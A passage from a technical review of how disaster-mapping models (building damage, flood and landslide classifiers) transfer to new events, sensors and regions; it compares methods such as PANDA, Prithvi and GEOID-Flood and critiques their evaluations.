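| PANDA | 50 damaged | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Treating unlabelled buildings as intact fails because many of them are damaged. Among 2,000 buildings drawn at random from the Palisades area, about 1,300 would be damaged, so the model would learn from 50 damaged buildings labelled correctly and about 1,300 labelled as intact.

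PANDA's result for Eaton is strong, since calling every building there damaged would give an F1 of only 0.25. In the Palisades area, the same method scores 0.79, because 65% of the buildings are damaged. PANDA's 0.83 is only a little better, and DCPL's 0.72 is worse. PANDA's lead of 0.02 over supervised training with 100 labels is also smaller than the variation between the supervised method's training runs. PANDA's advantage over calling every building damaged is larger in accuracy, at 82% compared with 65%.

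Calculations from F1, accuracy and the number of damaged buildings show that PANDA found about 72% of the damaged buildings in the Palisades area and about 88% in the Eaton area. In the Palisades area, it missed about 1,400 damaged buildings but raised almost no false alarms. With 400 labelled damaged buildings instead of 50, F1 in the Palisades area rose to 0.92.

The evaluation covered all buildings in each area, including the 50 that the analyst had labelled, but this inflates the scores very little. Even if PANDA got all 50 right, leaving them out would lower F1 by about 0.001 in the Eaton area and 0.002 in the Palisades area. With 400 labels, the effect is still below 0.01. The evaluation also included the 2,000 unlabelled buildings used for adaptation. This is closer to real use, since an agency wants a map of those same buildings, but it doesn't show how well the adapted model would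 do in a neighbouring town.

The labelling effort is hard to judge from the 50 labels alone, because it depends on how the analyst finds the damaged buildings. An analyst who checked random buildings in the Eaton area would look at about 350 to find 50 damaged ones. They would also identify 300 intact ones, and supervised training could use those labels without extra work. Going straight to the burned streets is faster, but it yields obvious ruins surrounded by other ruins. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the performance of positive-unlabelled learning may depend on which damaged buildings the analyst chooses. Damage in the Eaton area was also clustered, so the good score there is little evidence that the method can detect single burned houses in intact streets, which damage models often miss.

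### Negative transfer on three older disasters

Wang and colleagues also tested the methods on three xBD events held out of training: the Joplin tornado, the Lower Puna eruption and the Santa Rosa wildfire. They gave the methods that needed labels 400 labeled damaged buildings from the new event.

| F1 | Joplin tornado | Lower Puna eruption | Santa Rosa fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
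| TPDS, no labels | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| DCPL, no labels | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| PANDA, 400 damaged buildings | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

TPDS, another source-free method, more than doubled F1 on the eruption, but on the wildfire it lowered F1 from 0.41 to 0.24 and accuracy from 68% to 39%, a clear case of negative transfer. An agency without local labels could not have predicted this drop from the eruption results.

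Labels alone don't prevent this. PU-DA, an earlier method that combines domain adaptation with labelled positives, reached 0.67 on the eruption but 0.16 on the wildfire, well below the source-only model. Unlike PANDA, PU-DA needs an estimate of the damage share.

A method that uses no labels can also match PANDA. On the Santa Rosa fire, PLUE, which trains on pseudo-labels while allowing for their uncertainty, had an accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 96.2% for PANDA with 400 labels. PLUE was not tested in Los Angeles, so it is unknown whether it would have worked with a starting model that detected almost no damage.

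ImbPU trains on the new event's 400 labelled damaged buildings and its unlabelled buildings, without any past disasters. Its F1 was 0.85 on the tornado, 0.47 on the eruption and 0.53 on the wildfire. On all three events it scored higher than the source-only model, which trains on 14 past disasters without adaptation. PANDA, which uses both the past disasters and the new event's data, scored higher than ImbPU on all three.

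The team also tried RemoteCLIP, a foundation model pretrained on a large collection of satellite and aerial images. After fine-tuning on past disasters, it still did not perform well on the tornado and the eruption, and PANDA improved its results on both.

All these tests start from known building outlines. When Wang and colleagues instead used another network to outline buildings in pre-disaster images, PANDA's F1 barely changed for the tornado and the wildfire but dropped from 0.83 to 0.61 for the eruption.

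### A stronger starting model

The source-only scores in these tests are lower than earlier results. In *On Transfer Learning for Building Damage Assessment from Satellite Imagery*, Bouchard, Rancourt and colleagues (2022) trained a damage classifier on 17 xBD events and tested it on an eighteenth, holding out each event in turn. They counted major damage and destruction as damaged, as Wang and colleagues do.

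| Held-out event | Without local labels | After fine-tuning on local labels |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Rosa fire | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Woolsey fire | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Portugal wildfires | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Pinery bushfire | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Joplin tornado | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Lower Puna eruption | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Sunda Strait tsunami | 0.25 | 0.52 |

On the Santa Rosa fire, this classifier reached 0.92 without local labels. The source-only model of Wang and colleagues reached 0.41 on the same fire, and PANDA needed 400 labels to reach 0.91. The test buildings were not identical, but this can hardly explain such a large difference.

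Several features of Bouchard and colleagues' set-up could help the network recognize damage in a new disaster. They give it pictures from before and after the disaster, and a mask that marks the building. A burned house looks different in the two pictures even if the model has never seen that kind of ash or roof. They also weight damaged buildings five times as heavily in the loss, which makes the network less likely to label a building "intact". Their crops show more of the surroundings, and their training data include three more disasters. For Joplin, those included the two other tornadoes that Wang and colleagues had deliberately removed.

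The near-zero scores in Los Angeles are therefore evidence about one model, which uses only the picture taken after the fire. A model that compares pictures from before and after might have needed much less adaptation, but it might also have failed, as the scores of 0.41 and 0.49 for the fires in Australia and Portugal show.

Bouchard's (2021) thesis examines how many labels such fine-tuning needs. Without local labels, the classifier averaged an F1 of 0.59 across the 18 events. Experts from the World Food Programme advised that an F1 below 0.6 was unacceptable and one above 0.7 was good enough for operations. For most events, labelling more than 1,500 buildings, about 8% of those in an average xBD event, brought no significant gain. With fewer than 100 labelled buildings, training was unstable, partly because a small sample from a lightly hit area contains hardly any damaged buildings.

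In the journal paper, fine-tuning raised the number of events above 0.7 from nine to 12. The largest gain, from 0.09 to 0.85, was for Hurricane Michael, while Hurricane Harvey barely improved. The thesis reports a large gain for Harvey and little for Michael, so one of the two documents probably has the names switched. Fine-tuning lowered F1 for Joplin by 0.04, a mild case of negative transfer even though the labels were correct.

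Wang and colleagues needed far fewer labels in Los Angeles, where even ordinary training on 100 buildings gave an F1 above 0.8. Damage from fires like these is easy to learn from few labels. Bouchard notes that the Santa Rosa fire left buildings either intact or destroyed, so a small sample covers most of what the classifier needs to recognise.

### Adapting to a hurricane with most of its labels

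Mouradi and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation*, used many more labels. They fine-tuned the xView2 winner's 12 networks on Ida-BD, a set of 87 image pairs of Louisiana before and after Hurricane Ida. They used 80% of the images for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. They also tried blending the images with versions that emphasise edges, contrast or fine detail.

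| Version | Intact | Minor | Major | Destroyed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended images, no fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.174 |
| Blended images, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.524 |
| Ordinary colour images, fine-tuned | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.552 |
| Sharpened images, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.555 |

Without fine-tuning, the networks detected buildings well, with an F1 of 0.87, but detected almost no damage. Mouradi and Kshirsagar conclude that supervised adaptation is indispensable. Their comparison probably exaggerates its benefit, because the networks without fine-tuning received blended images unlike those they had trained on, which added an artificial shift in appearance to the real one. An earlier system that they use as a benchmark had a macro-F1 of about 0.27 on Ida-BD without adaptation, and Hasan and Yeum's graph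 network, which worked from known outlines, reached 0.34.

The benefit of sharpening, 0.003, is too small to mean much on a test set of about nine image pairs. F1 for destroyed buildings ranged from 0 to 0.52 across the fine-tuned versions, so it is very sensitive to small changes.

The fine-tuned scores also measure something different from PANDA's. The networks were fine-tuned on about 70 labelled image pairs of the same hurricane, which showed the local roofs, light and damage, so the test is nearly in-distribution. An agency with that many labels would already have mapped most of the area by hand. Macro-F1 still stayed below 0.56, which suggests that minor and major hurricane damage are hard to grade even with plentiful local labels. CORAL, which needs no local labels, raised the earlier system's macro-F1 only from 0.27 to 0.28 and slightly lowered its F1 for major damage.

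### Using a general segmentation model

*Generalizable Disaster Damage Assessment via Change Detection with Vision Foundation Model* (Ahn, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduces DAVI, a method that also checks for damage with a model from outside the disaster archive. That model is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a foundation model that outlines objects in all kinds of images. Given the word "building", SAM marks the buildings in pictures from before and after the disaster and gives each a confidence score. A collapsed house gets a lower score after the disaster because it no longer resembles a building.

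DAVI marks a pixel as damaged if this drop exceeds a threshold, or if a damage model trained on past disasters flags it. Accepting either signal raises recall but also lets in false alarms from both. To reduce these, DAVI repeats the prediction on altered copies of the images and keeps the adapting model's new damage labels only where the results barely change. It also removes all damage labels from image pairs that appear unchanged overall. It then trains the adapting model on the remaining labels.

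Ahn and colleagues report that DAVI outperformed other methods that use no labels from the target region on xBD events, and that it also worked on the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. DAVI uses SAM, which addresses a weakness of self-training because SAM's errors may differ from those of the damage model.

However, the two signals are not fully independent. DAVI chooses SAM's threshold by testing several values and keeping the one whose damage map has the highest F1 against the old model's map. If the old model detects only two damaged buildings among thousands, as in the Palisades area, the best agreement may come from a threshold so strict that SAM detects hardly any either. DAVI would then fail in the cases where a second signal is most useful. The method also depends on damage that makes a building no longer look like a building, so it suits burned-out houses better than flooded houses with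 intact roofs.

### The maps made during the fires

Microsoft's AI for Good lab mapped both Los Angeles fires while they were still burning, without waiting for a new adaptation method. It used satellite images from 8 to 11 January 2025. The lab's tool compares images from before and after a disaster and estimates the percentage of damage, as GeekWire reported after the 2023 fires on Maui. Vantor (2025), which supplied some of the Los Angeles images, describes online viewers where users could check the damage estimates against the images.

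These maps were also the starting point for the labels that Wang and colleagues used to score their methods. Experts first reviewed and corrected Microsoft's labels, but if they missed some errors, the scores would favor models that repeated those errors over models that were right. The size of this effect is unknown, but it makes small differences between methods harder to trust.

The counts also show how much the share of damaged buildings depends on the area mapped. Microsoft's *LA Fires* (2025) lists 156,102 buildings in the Eaton study area and estimates that 8,682, or 5.6%, were damaged. The share was 14% in the smaller area that Wang and colleagues used. Ground crews worked within and near the Eaton fire's perimeter, and by 13 January they had inspected 4,547 structures and classed 1,897, or 42%, as destroyed, according to Direct Relief's *Which Health Facilities Have Been Impacted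 by L.A. Area Fires* (2025). For the Palisades fire, Microsoft counted 6,803 damaged structures out of 18,538, or 37%, compared with 65% in the area that Wang and colleagues used.

Mapping a wider area lowers precision, even if the model doesn't change, when a smaller share of the buildings in it is damaged. The example classifier from the first section, which finds 80% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5% of intact ones, would have a precision of 0.92 if 42% of buildings were damaged, 0.73 if 14% were and 0.49 if 5.6% were. Part of a proportion shift can therefore come from the analyst's choice of boundary. If the fire's perimeter is known, restricting the map to it removes many false alarms without any adaptation, but would miss houses outside the perimeter that were set alight by embers.

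Photographs from the ground show damage that satellites miss. *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery* (2025) tested vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on photographs of houses in the two fires, taken from several sides. The prompts asked, for example, whether the house was destroyed or its windows broken. Changing the questions changed the label for some lightly damaged houses. From the same photographs, one version of the procedure returned "no damage" while another returned "affected", citing evidence such as melted vinyl fencing. Wang and colleagues would count these houses as undamaged, so a satellite map could score perfectly by their rule and still leave out homes that need repairs.

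## Flood maps in regions and on sensors outside the training data

A flood classifier has to find water, which varies less from place to place than houses do. Over open fields, flood maps often transfer better than damage maps. They are least reliable in cities and forests. Their scores also depend heavily on whether the reference map includes rivers and lakes or only the flood.

### How water looks to optical sensors and to radar

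Water reflects little light, and almost none in the near infrared, where leaves are very bright. The normalized difference water index uses this contrast:

NDWI = (green − near-infrared) / (green + near-infrared)

Each term is the share of light that a surface reflects in that band. A lake that reflects 6% of green light and 2% of near-infrared light has an index of 0.5, while a field that reflects 8% of green and 40% of near-infrared has an index of −0.67. In *High-Resolution Flood Mapping With Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2*, Ma, Feinstein and colleagues (2026) give their network this index and three similar ones along with the original bands. They warn that shadows, asphalt and dark roofs can still be mistaken for water.

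In a radar image, smooth water looks dark because it reflects the pulse away from the satellite, while rough ground scatters some of it back. *Geospatial Artificial Intelligence for Satellite-Based Flood Extent Mapping* (Lee and Li, 2025) describes two exceptions to this pattern. Tarmac is as smooth as water and looks just as dark. Flooded ground beside a wall or a tree trunk can look bright because the pulse bounces off the water, hits the upright surface and returns to the satellite.

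| Setting | Optical image | Radar image |
|---|---|---|
| City | Asphalt, roofs and shadows resemble water, and a street may be narrower than a pixel | Flooded streets may look bright, and dry tarmac looks dark |
| Trees | The canopy hides the water | Flooded trunks may look bright |
| Mountains | Shaded slopes resemble water | Slopes hidden from the beam look dark |
| Cloud | Thick cloud hides the water, and its shadow resembles water | Little effect, though heavy rain weakens the signal |

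Cloud is the main reason to use radar for floods. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which cloud left only 28% of flood events observable by Sentinel-2. But a single radar image can't distinguish a flooded field from a permanent lake, because both are dark, so telling them apart requires an earlier image or a map of permanent water.

### Sen1Floods11 and the flood in Bolivia

Many flood models train on Sen1Floods11, a collection of 4,831 square image tiles, called chips, from 11 floods between 2016 and 2019. Each chip covers about 5 by 5 kilometres and has a Sentinel-1 radar image and a Sentinel-2 optical image with 10-metre pixels. Annotators labelled 446 of the chips by hand. *A Controlled Evaluation of Model Rankings and Input Reliance* (Phunjanna, Karacs and Ngamkhanong, 2026) describes the usual split of 252 chips for training, 89 for validation, 90 for testing and a separate set of 15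 from Bolivia. The ordinary test chips show floods that also appear in the training data, so only the Bolivian chips test a model on an unfamiliar flood. The training, validation and ordinary test sets each include all ten other regions. The labels mark all water, including rivers and lakes.

Bolivia became the usual place to compare CNNs with Prithvi, a foundation model from NASA and IBM. Prithvi is a transformer that learns from unlabelled satellite images by reconstructing patches that its trainers have hidden. Engineers then fine-tune it on flood labels. Li and Lee (2023), in *Assessment of a new GeoAI foundation model for flood inundation mapping*, tested the first version against CNNs and other transformers, and reported that it had an advantage in regions it had not seen. *Prithvi-Complimentary Adaptive Fusion Encoder (CAFE)* (2026) lists later results next to those of its own model:

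| IoU for water | Ordinary test | Bolivia |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a segmentation CNN | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Prithvi 1.0 | – | 0.72 |
| U-Prithvi, a combination of the two | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Prithvi-CAFE, another combination | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The U-Net scored highest on regions in its training data and lowest in Bolivia. Prithvi alone did barely better than the U-Net in Bolivia, and the clear gains there came from combining a pretrained transformer with a CNN.

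Fifteen chips from one flood aren't enough to rank the models reliably, though, since rankings are unstable even on the 90 ordinary test chips. Phunjanna and colleagues trained their two best radar models three times each, and the first model's lead in IoU was 0.019, 0 and 0.006. Giving each region equal weight instead of pooling all pixels also changed the order of the models in one of those runs.

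### Prithvi-EO-2.0 on 19 unfamiliar floods

Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*. They applied the newer Prithvi-EO-2.0, without further training, to 19 floods from 2017 to 2025 on six continents. The model has about 600 million parameters and was pretrained on 4.2 million unlabelled chips, then fine-tuned on Sen1Floods11. The input was optical imagery from Landsat and Sentinel-2, resampled to 30-metre pixels.

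Mean IoU was 0.46, compared with 0.83 for water on the benchmark, even though Prithvi had been pretrained on millions of images from around the world. Its encoder, the part that extracts features, is a transformer, so large drops in accuracy on new events are not limited to CNNs.

F1 ranged from 0.24 for Typhoon Yagi in Myanmar to 0.88 for the 2023 dam collapse in Libya. In Libya, where the score comes from a single image chip, the water lay in one continuous sheet over bare ground. In Myanmar, cloud covered about a third of the area and trees stood among the fields.

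Accuracy varied more by land type than by flood type. IoU was 52% on cropland, 45% in wetland and 41% on grassland, but only 4% under trees and in built-up areas. Mean F1 ranged from 0.55 for flash floods to 0.69 for river floods, but there were only three flash floods and six river floods.

Kolluru and colleagues conclude that land cover and cloud limit transfer more than distance from the training regions does. Their table gives some support for this. Six of the 19 floods were in countries on the list of Sen1Floods11 events: two in the United States and one each in India, Nigeria, Spain and Sri Lanka. These six had a mean F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.64 for the other 13. But cloud cover alone is a poor predictor of F1. The Philippine flood lost 47% of its area to cloud and still reached an F1 of 0.76. In the text, Kolluru and colleagues describe this event as one of the weakest, with an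 F1 of 0.39, but in the table that is Sri Lanka's score.

The reason the model failed in cities is less clear. Kolluru and colleagues attribute most of the failure to optical images with 30-metre pixels, in which streets, roofs and shadows blend together. They also note that Sen1Floods11 contains few urban floods. Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that optical sensors can do much better. With 10-metre pixels and training chips chosen to include cities, their network reached an F1 of 0.79 on urban structures. That test used the same parts of the United States as the training data, so it doesn't show how well such a network would do in an unfamiliar city.

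Kolluru and colleagues scored the maps against a radar product, but radar also has difficulty among buildings and trees. The 4% is therefore the agreement between two maps that are both unreliable there. The paper still advises agencies to use radar products or finer images for such areas, and finer images are the safer choice.

The results also don't fully support the paper's recommendation to use the model for river and dam floods over open land. The paper says that F1 is consistently above 0.7 for these floods, but measured against the radar product, three of the six river floods and two of the three dam floods scored below 0.7.

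For an agency without labels, the shape of the predicted flood is a more useful guide to a map's accuracy. The team counted the separate patches of water per square kilometre of mapped flood and found 1.3 in Libya and 30 in Myanmar. All maps with fewer than 5 patches had an F1 above 0.7, and none with more than 15 exceeded 0.5. An analyst can calculate this number on the first day and distrust a map made up of many small patches. However, the thresholds come from the same 19 floods, and nobody has tested them on others yet.

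### Flood water or all surface water

The mean IoU of 0.46 comes from Copernicus Global Flood Monitoring (GFM), which combines three algorithms for Sentinel-1 radar. GFM maps flood water but not permanent rivers and lakes. For 12 of the floods, the team also used a NASA product, OPERA DSWx, which maps all surface water from optical images.

Suppose a district has 60 square kilometres of flood water and 40 of rivers and lakes. A perfect map of all water, scored against a reference that labels only flood water, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.60. Scoring a perfect flood-only map against an all-water reference reverses the two values. IoU is 0.60 in both cases, entirely because of label-definition shift.

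The real scores follow this pattern. The published averages cover 19 floods for GFM and 12 for DSWx, so the table below uses only the 12 floods with scores for both.

| Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFM, mean of 12 floods | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| DSWx, mean of 12 floods | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| GFM, Nigeria | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| DSWx, Nigeria | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

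More than three quarters of the area flagged in Nigeria was a false alarm by GFM's definition, but almost none of it was by DSWx's. The choice of reference also changes which places look difficult. Among the 12 floods, the Valencia, Spain, flood had the seventh-highest F1 against GFM and the second-highest against DSWx. Kolluru and colleagues report a useful F1, above 0.7, for ten of the 19 floods, but they count a flood if it reaches that score against either reference. If only GFM is used, seven floods qualify.

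The team removed known permanent water from the model's maps before scoring them, so rivers and lakes can't fully explain why the model mapped more flooding than GFM. In Nigeria, much of the extra area was wetland and cropland, and the team suggests that the model flagged waterlogged fields that radar did not register as flooded. DSWx only partly supports the view that this was real water, because it uses the same kind of optical image as Prithvi, and the same shadow could cause errors in both.

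The deletion should also lower recall against DSWx, because every deleted lake counts as missed. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the deletion was one of four corrections. Together with filters for terrain shadow, haze and dense vegetation, it removed only 2.6% of the flagged area.

Different definitions therefore explain part of the gap between 0.83 and 0.46, but probably not most of it. Switching the 12 floods to the all-water reference raised IoU by 0.09, but a mean of 0.49 is still far below the benchmark. The flood labels in xBD grade damage to buildings, so they can't replace either reference.

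### Faults outside the model

The first map of the 2024 flood in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had a precision of 4.9% and a recall of 4.6% when scored against DSWx. After repairs to the surrounding software and the scoring, but no change to the model, precision rose to 82% and recall to 72%.

The faults included a misplaced map, a reference from a different date and the mismatch in definitions. A small displacement can ruin a score. A river 60 metres wide is two pixels across at this resolution, so a map shifted two pixels to one side does not overlap the true river. Kolluru and colleagues list 23 kinds of fault across the whole process. Obtaining and preparing the images accounted for 42% of the interruptions. Some faults stopped the program, but others, such as different codes for missing data, silently made the maps worse.

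The team rescaled the input bands with the averages from Prithvi's pretraining images, because rescaling each scene by its own averages lowered accuracy. Accuracy may have dropped because water darkens a scene, and rescaling by the scene's own averages hides part of this. The team's choice goes against the idea behind AdaBN, which rescales a network's internal values to suit each new disaster.

The paper concludes that faults like these, rather than the model's capacity, caused most of the initial error. The results for Brazil strongly support this, but the faults don't explain the low scores that remained in Myanmar and Sri Lanka after the repairs. The team found and fixed the faults while checking results on these same floods, so testing on a twentieth flood might reveal new ones.

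### Three sensors and regions left out of training

*Assessing Geo-Foundational Models for Flood Inundation Mapping* (Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) tested models on whole regions held out of training, while keeping the labelling rule the same. The data came from FloodPlanet, a collection of 19 floods that annotators outlined by hand on PlanetScope images with 3-metre pixels. Most of these images have Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 counterparts taken within 72 hours of them. The team fine-tuned three foundation models separately for each sensor, leaving out Spain, Ghana, Somalia, Cambodia and Bangladesh in turn.

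| Mean IoU | PlanetScope (optical, 3 m) | Sentinel-2 (optical, 10 m) | Sentinel-1 (radar, 10 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi 2.0, Spain | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Clay, Spain | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| DOFA, Spain | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Prithvi 2.0, five regions | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Clay, five regions | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| DOFA, five regions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Averaged over the five regions, the models' scores differ by at most 0.05 on any one sensor, while switching from PlanetScope to radar lowers their scores by about 0.2. An agency would therefore improve its flood maps more by using a better image than by using a better model.

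The Spanish flood hit dense urban areas. A street 9 metres wide is three pixels across in a PlanetScope image but less than one in a Sentinel-2 image, where it merges with the roofs on either side. All three models did best on PlanetScope, and the maps from both Sentinel satellites lost much of the detail between buildings. Clay and DOFA did worst on radar, as one would expect among walls that bounce the signal back. Prithvi did better on radar than on Sentinel-2, even though its pretraining included no radar and the team had to feed the two radar channels into inputs meant for blue and green light. The same arrangement scored only 0.32 in Ghana, so the Spanish result is no sign that Prithvi handles radar reliably. (The paper's text gives Prithvi 0.58 on Sentinel-2 in Spain, but only the table's 0.49 agrees with the F1 of 0.66.)

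The comparison favours PlanetScope because the labels are based on its images. A Sentinel image taken two days later may show less water, and a model that mapped this correctly would score lower. The experiment also doesn't test a change of sensor, since each model was tested on images from the same sensor it was trained on.

Holding out a region lowered scores much less here than in the Prithvi test on 19 floods. With a random split of the images, Clay scored 0.79 on PlanetScope and 0.72 on Sentinel-2. On the five held-out regions, it averaged 0.72 and 0.66. These gaps are only rough because the test sites differ between the two experiments, but they are consistent with different labels and processing having caused part of Prithvi's much larger loss.

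Kaushik and colleagues also compared Clay on PlanetScope images with published U-Net results for all 19 floods, with each flood left out of training in turn. Clay averaged 0.73 and the U-Net 0.69. Clay scored higher on ten floods, lower on eight and the same on one. Its largest gains were on floods where the U-Net did badly, such as those in Nigeria (0.81 against 0.54) and Uzbekistan (0.63 against 0.37). The U-Net scored higher in Spain (0.82 against 0.70) and Bolivia (0.75 against 0.72), although a U-Net came last on the Sen1Floods11 chips from Bolivia. A result for one held-out flood is therefore weak evidence of which type of model transfers better.

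Clay also needed fewer labels. Trained on only five large PlanetScope images, it reached an IoU of 0.64, compared with 0.35 for DOFA and 0.24 for Prithvi. Clay's encoder stayed frozen in these tests, so only a small part of the model had to be trained. Training all of Clay on the full training set gave an IoU between 0.30 and 0.81, depending on the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights. With the encoder frozen, the IoU was 0.79. An agency with few labels would struggle to find the right learning rate, so freezing the encoder is safer.

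### Five training sets and the floods of 2026

Kolluru and colleagues argue that more varied flood labels might help where more pretraining would not. Chiriaco, Barco and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this idea so far in *GEOID-Flood*. They built a collection of 219 floods in 65 countries from maps that the Copernicus Emergency Management Service had made for relief agencies. They then trained a U-Net with an encoder from TerraMind, another foundation model, on five collections separately. They tested each version on floods from February and March 2026, after all the training images.

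The team re-downloaded the radar images for every collection and processed them the same way, which removes one of the usual differences between datasets. To separate floodwater from permanent water, the program maps water in radar images from before and after the event. Water that appears only in the later map counts as flood.

| Training collection | Floods in collection | IoU, all water | IoU, flood only | IoU, flood only, frozen encoder |
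|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFlood | 95 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Sen1Floods11 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| WorldFloods v2 | 144 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Kuro Siwo | 43 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GEOID-Flood | 219, including the test floods | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The largest and most varied collection gave the best results, but the number of floods doesn't explain how the other datasets ranked. Kuro Siwo, which has 43 floods, beat WorldFloods, which has 144. Sen1Floods11 has only 11, yet it matched WorldFloods with full fine-tuning. Labels probably explain some of this. Radar specialists drew Kuro Siwo's labels by hand, while the WorldFloods labels come from optical images that the team had to pair with radar images taken up to two days earlier or later. MMFlood scored low for a different reason. Flooded pixels are rare in it, which the team believes made full fine-tuning unstable. Freezing the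 encoder raised its flood IoU from 0.38 to 0.51.

GEOID-Flood also has an advantage unrelated to variety, because its training and test labels come from the same emergency service and were processed the same way. If that service tends to draw flood edges too far out, a network trained on its maps will do the same and score higher on the test as a result. The permanent-water labels in both sets also come from the same small model. A network trained on another collection could therefore map the water equally well and still score lower.

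Chiriaco and colleagues recognise the problem but rely on different scores in different sections. In their results, they say that the shared permanent-water labels partly explain the lead on all water, and that the flood scores confirm a real gain. In their conclusion, they base the claim on all water, because the collections agree most closely on what counts as water. The shared origin affects both scores. The lead over the next-best collection is about 0.04 for all water and 0.06 for floods, small enough that a difference in drawing style could account for much of it. A fair test would need flood maps from people who had labelled none of the five collections.

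Even so, the choice of training data seems to matter more than the choice of network. On the collection's ordinary test set, fully fine-tuned encoders of very different sizes and origins had flood IoUs between 0.42 and 0.48. Changing the training data raised the score on the 2026 floods from 0.38 to 0.60. Those floods were probably also easier to map than the ones in the ordinary test set, where a similar TerraMind network scored only 0.48. If new floods are easy to map, a model can therefore score well on them despite a generalization gap.

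### Carrying labels from optical to radar images

People can outline water much more easily in an optical image than in a grainy radar one, so Ma and colleagues used optical images to produce the training labels for a radar network. They marked the water in 146 optical Sentinel-2 images of the United States by hand and trained an optical network on them. That network then labelled Sentinel-2 images taken within 24 hours of a radar image, and they used those labels to train the radar network. Only 61 of the 7,846 radar images had labels made by hand.

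The two satellites don't line up exactly. The same riverbank can lie up to 20 metres apart in the two images, which is two pixels. A radar network trained on such labels learns to draw water slightly beside its true position. Ma and colleagues therefore let the label slide during training:

loss = the smallest value of L(label moved by dx and dy, prediction), for dx and dy from −2 to 2 pixels

Here L is an ordinary loss. The program tries all 25 positions of the label and trains on the one that fits best, so a canal drawn in the right place no longer counts as an error when its label lies two pixels too far south.

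The team measured the benefit on eight test images that they had aligned by hand to remove the displacement from the labels. Sliding labels raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, from 0.765 to 0.779, and raised IoU by only 0.01. The gain was consistent over ten training runs, but there were only eight images, all from the country that supplied the training data. On the full test set, where the labels are still displaced, the method made no significant difference. A second network that removed speckle made the radar images look much cleaner but did not significantly improve the flood maps.

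The method also passes the optical network's mistakes on to the radar network. When the team ran the optical network on more than 10,000 new images, it marked mountain shadow, asphalt and wet sand as water. It had been trained mainly on images from around Texas and Illinois, so much of this terrain was unfamiliar. The team inspected the labels and discarded poor ones, including those from mountains and snowy regions. This kept many errors out of the radar training set but also removed the landscapes the radar network most needed to learn.

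## Landslide detection in unfamiliar terrain and seasons

A landslide strips soil and plants from a slope, so from above it usually looks like a bare patch in green surroundings. But much of the ground is also bare in dry regions, after a harvest or in winter, so a network that has learned to find bare patches raises many false alarms.

### A bare scar and the things that resemble it

A typical landslide leaves a scar high on the slope, a track below it and a heap of debris at the foot. Ghorbanzadeh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Landslide4Sense*, compared the average brightness of landslide pixels and other pixels in four regions. Landslides were brighter in almost every band of the satellite image. The difference was largest in red light and just beyond it, and smallest in the near infrared. This fits the loss of vegetation, because leaves absorb most red light. The normalized difference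 vegetation index measures the effect:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Suppose a summer forest reflects 4% of red light and 38% of near-infrared light, and a fresh landslide scar reflects 20% and 35%. The forest has a normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) of 0.81 and the scar 0.27. In winter, the same forest without leaves might reflect 14% and 24%, for an NDVI of 0.26. NDVI can then no longer separate the forest from the scar, which is still at 0.27.

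*GeoPhysAdapter* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) lists bare ground, river bars, roads and mines as common false alarms in landslide detection. Classifiers can also mistake farmland and leafless woods for landslides.

| Look-alike | Resemblance to a landslide | Possible way to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel riverbed | Pale, bare and elongated | Nearly flat, along a channel |
| Road or road cutting | Bare strip across a slope | Even width, visible before the event |
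| Quarry or mine | Bare rock on steep ground | Visible before the event |
| Ploughed field | Bare soil | Straight edges, usually a gentle slope |
| Leafless forest | Little green vegetation | Turns green again in spring |

Geology mainly changes how landslides look. For example, a slide in pale volcanic ash looks different from one in dark red soil. Land cover and season mainly change how everything else looks. A new region often brings both kinds of change.

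### Training in one country and testing in another

*A comprehensive transferability evaluation of U-Net and ResU-Net for landslide detection* (Ghorbanzadeh, Crivellari and colleagues, 2021) is an early test of landslide detection in unfamiliar terrain. It used free Sentinel-2 images with 10-metre pixels from three areas.

| Area | Trigger | Landslides | Average size | Image date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
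| Western Taitung, Taiwan | Typhoon, August 2009 | 895 | 344 pixels | July 2016 |
| Shuzheng Valley, China | Earthquake, August 2017 | 212 | 116 pixels | July 2018 |
| Eastern Iburi, Japan | Earthquake after a typhoon, September 2018 | About 4,940 | 87 pixels | August 2019 |

The team used 60% of each area for training and 40% for testing. They trained two segmentation CNNs, U-Net and ResU-Net, on each area alone and on all three together. ResU-Net is a U-Net in which each block of layers adds its input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The table gives F1 for networks that process 64 × 64 pixel squares, with ResU-Net first and U-Net second.

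| Training area | Tested in Taiwan | Tested in China | Tested in Japan |
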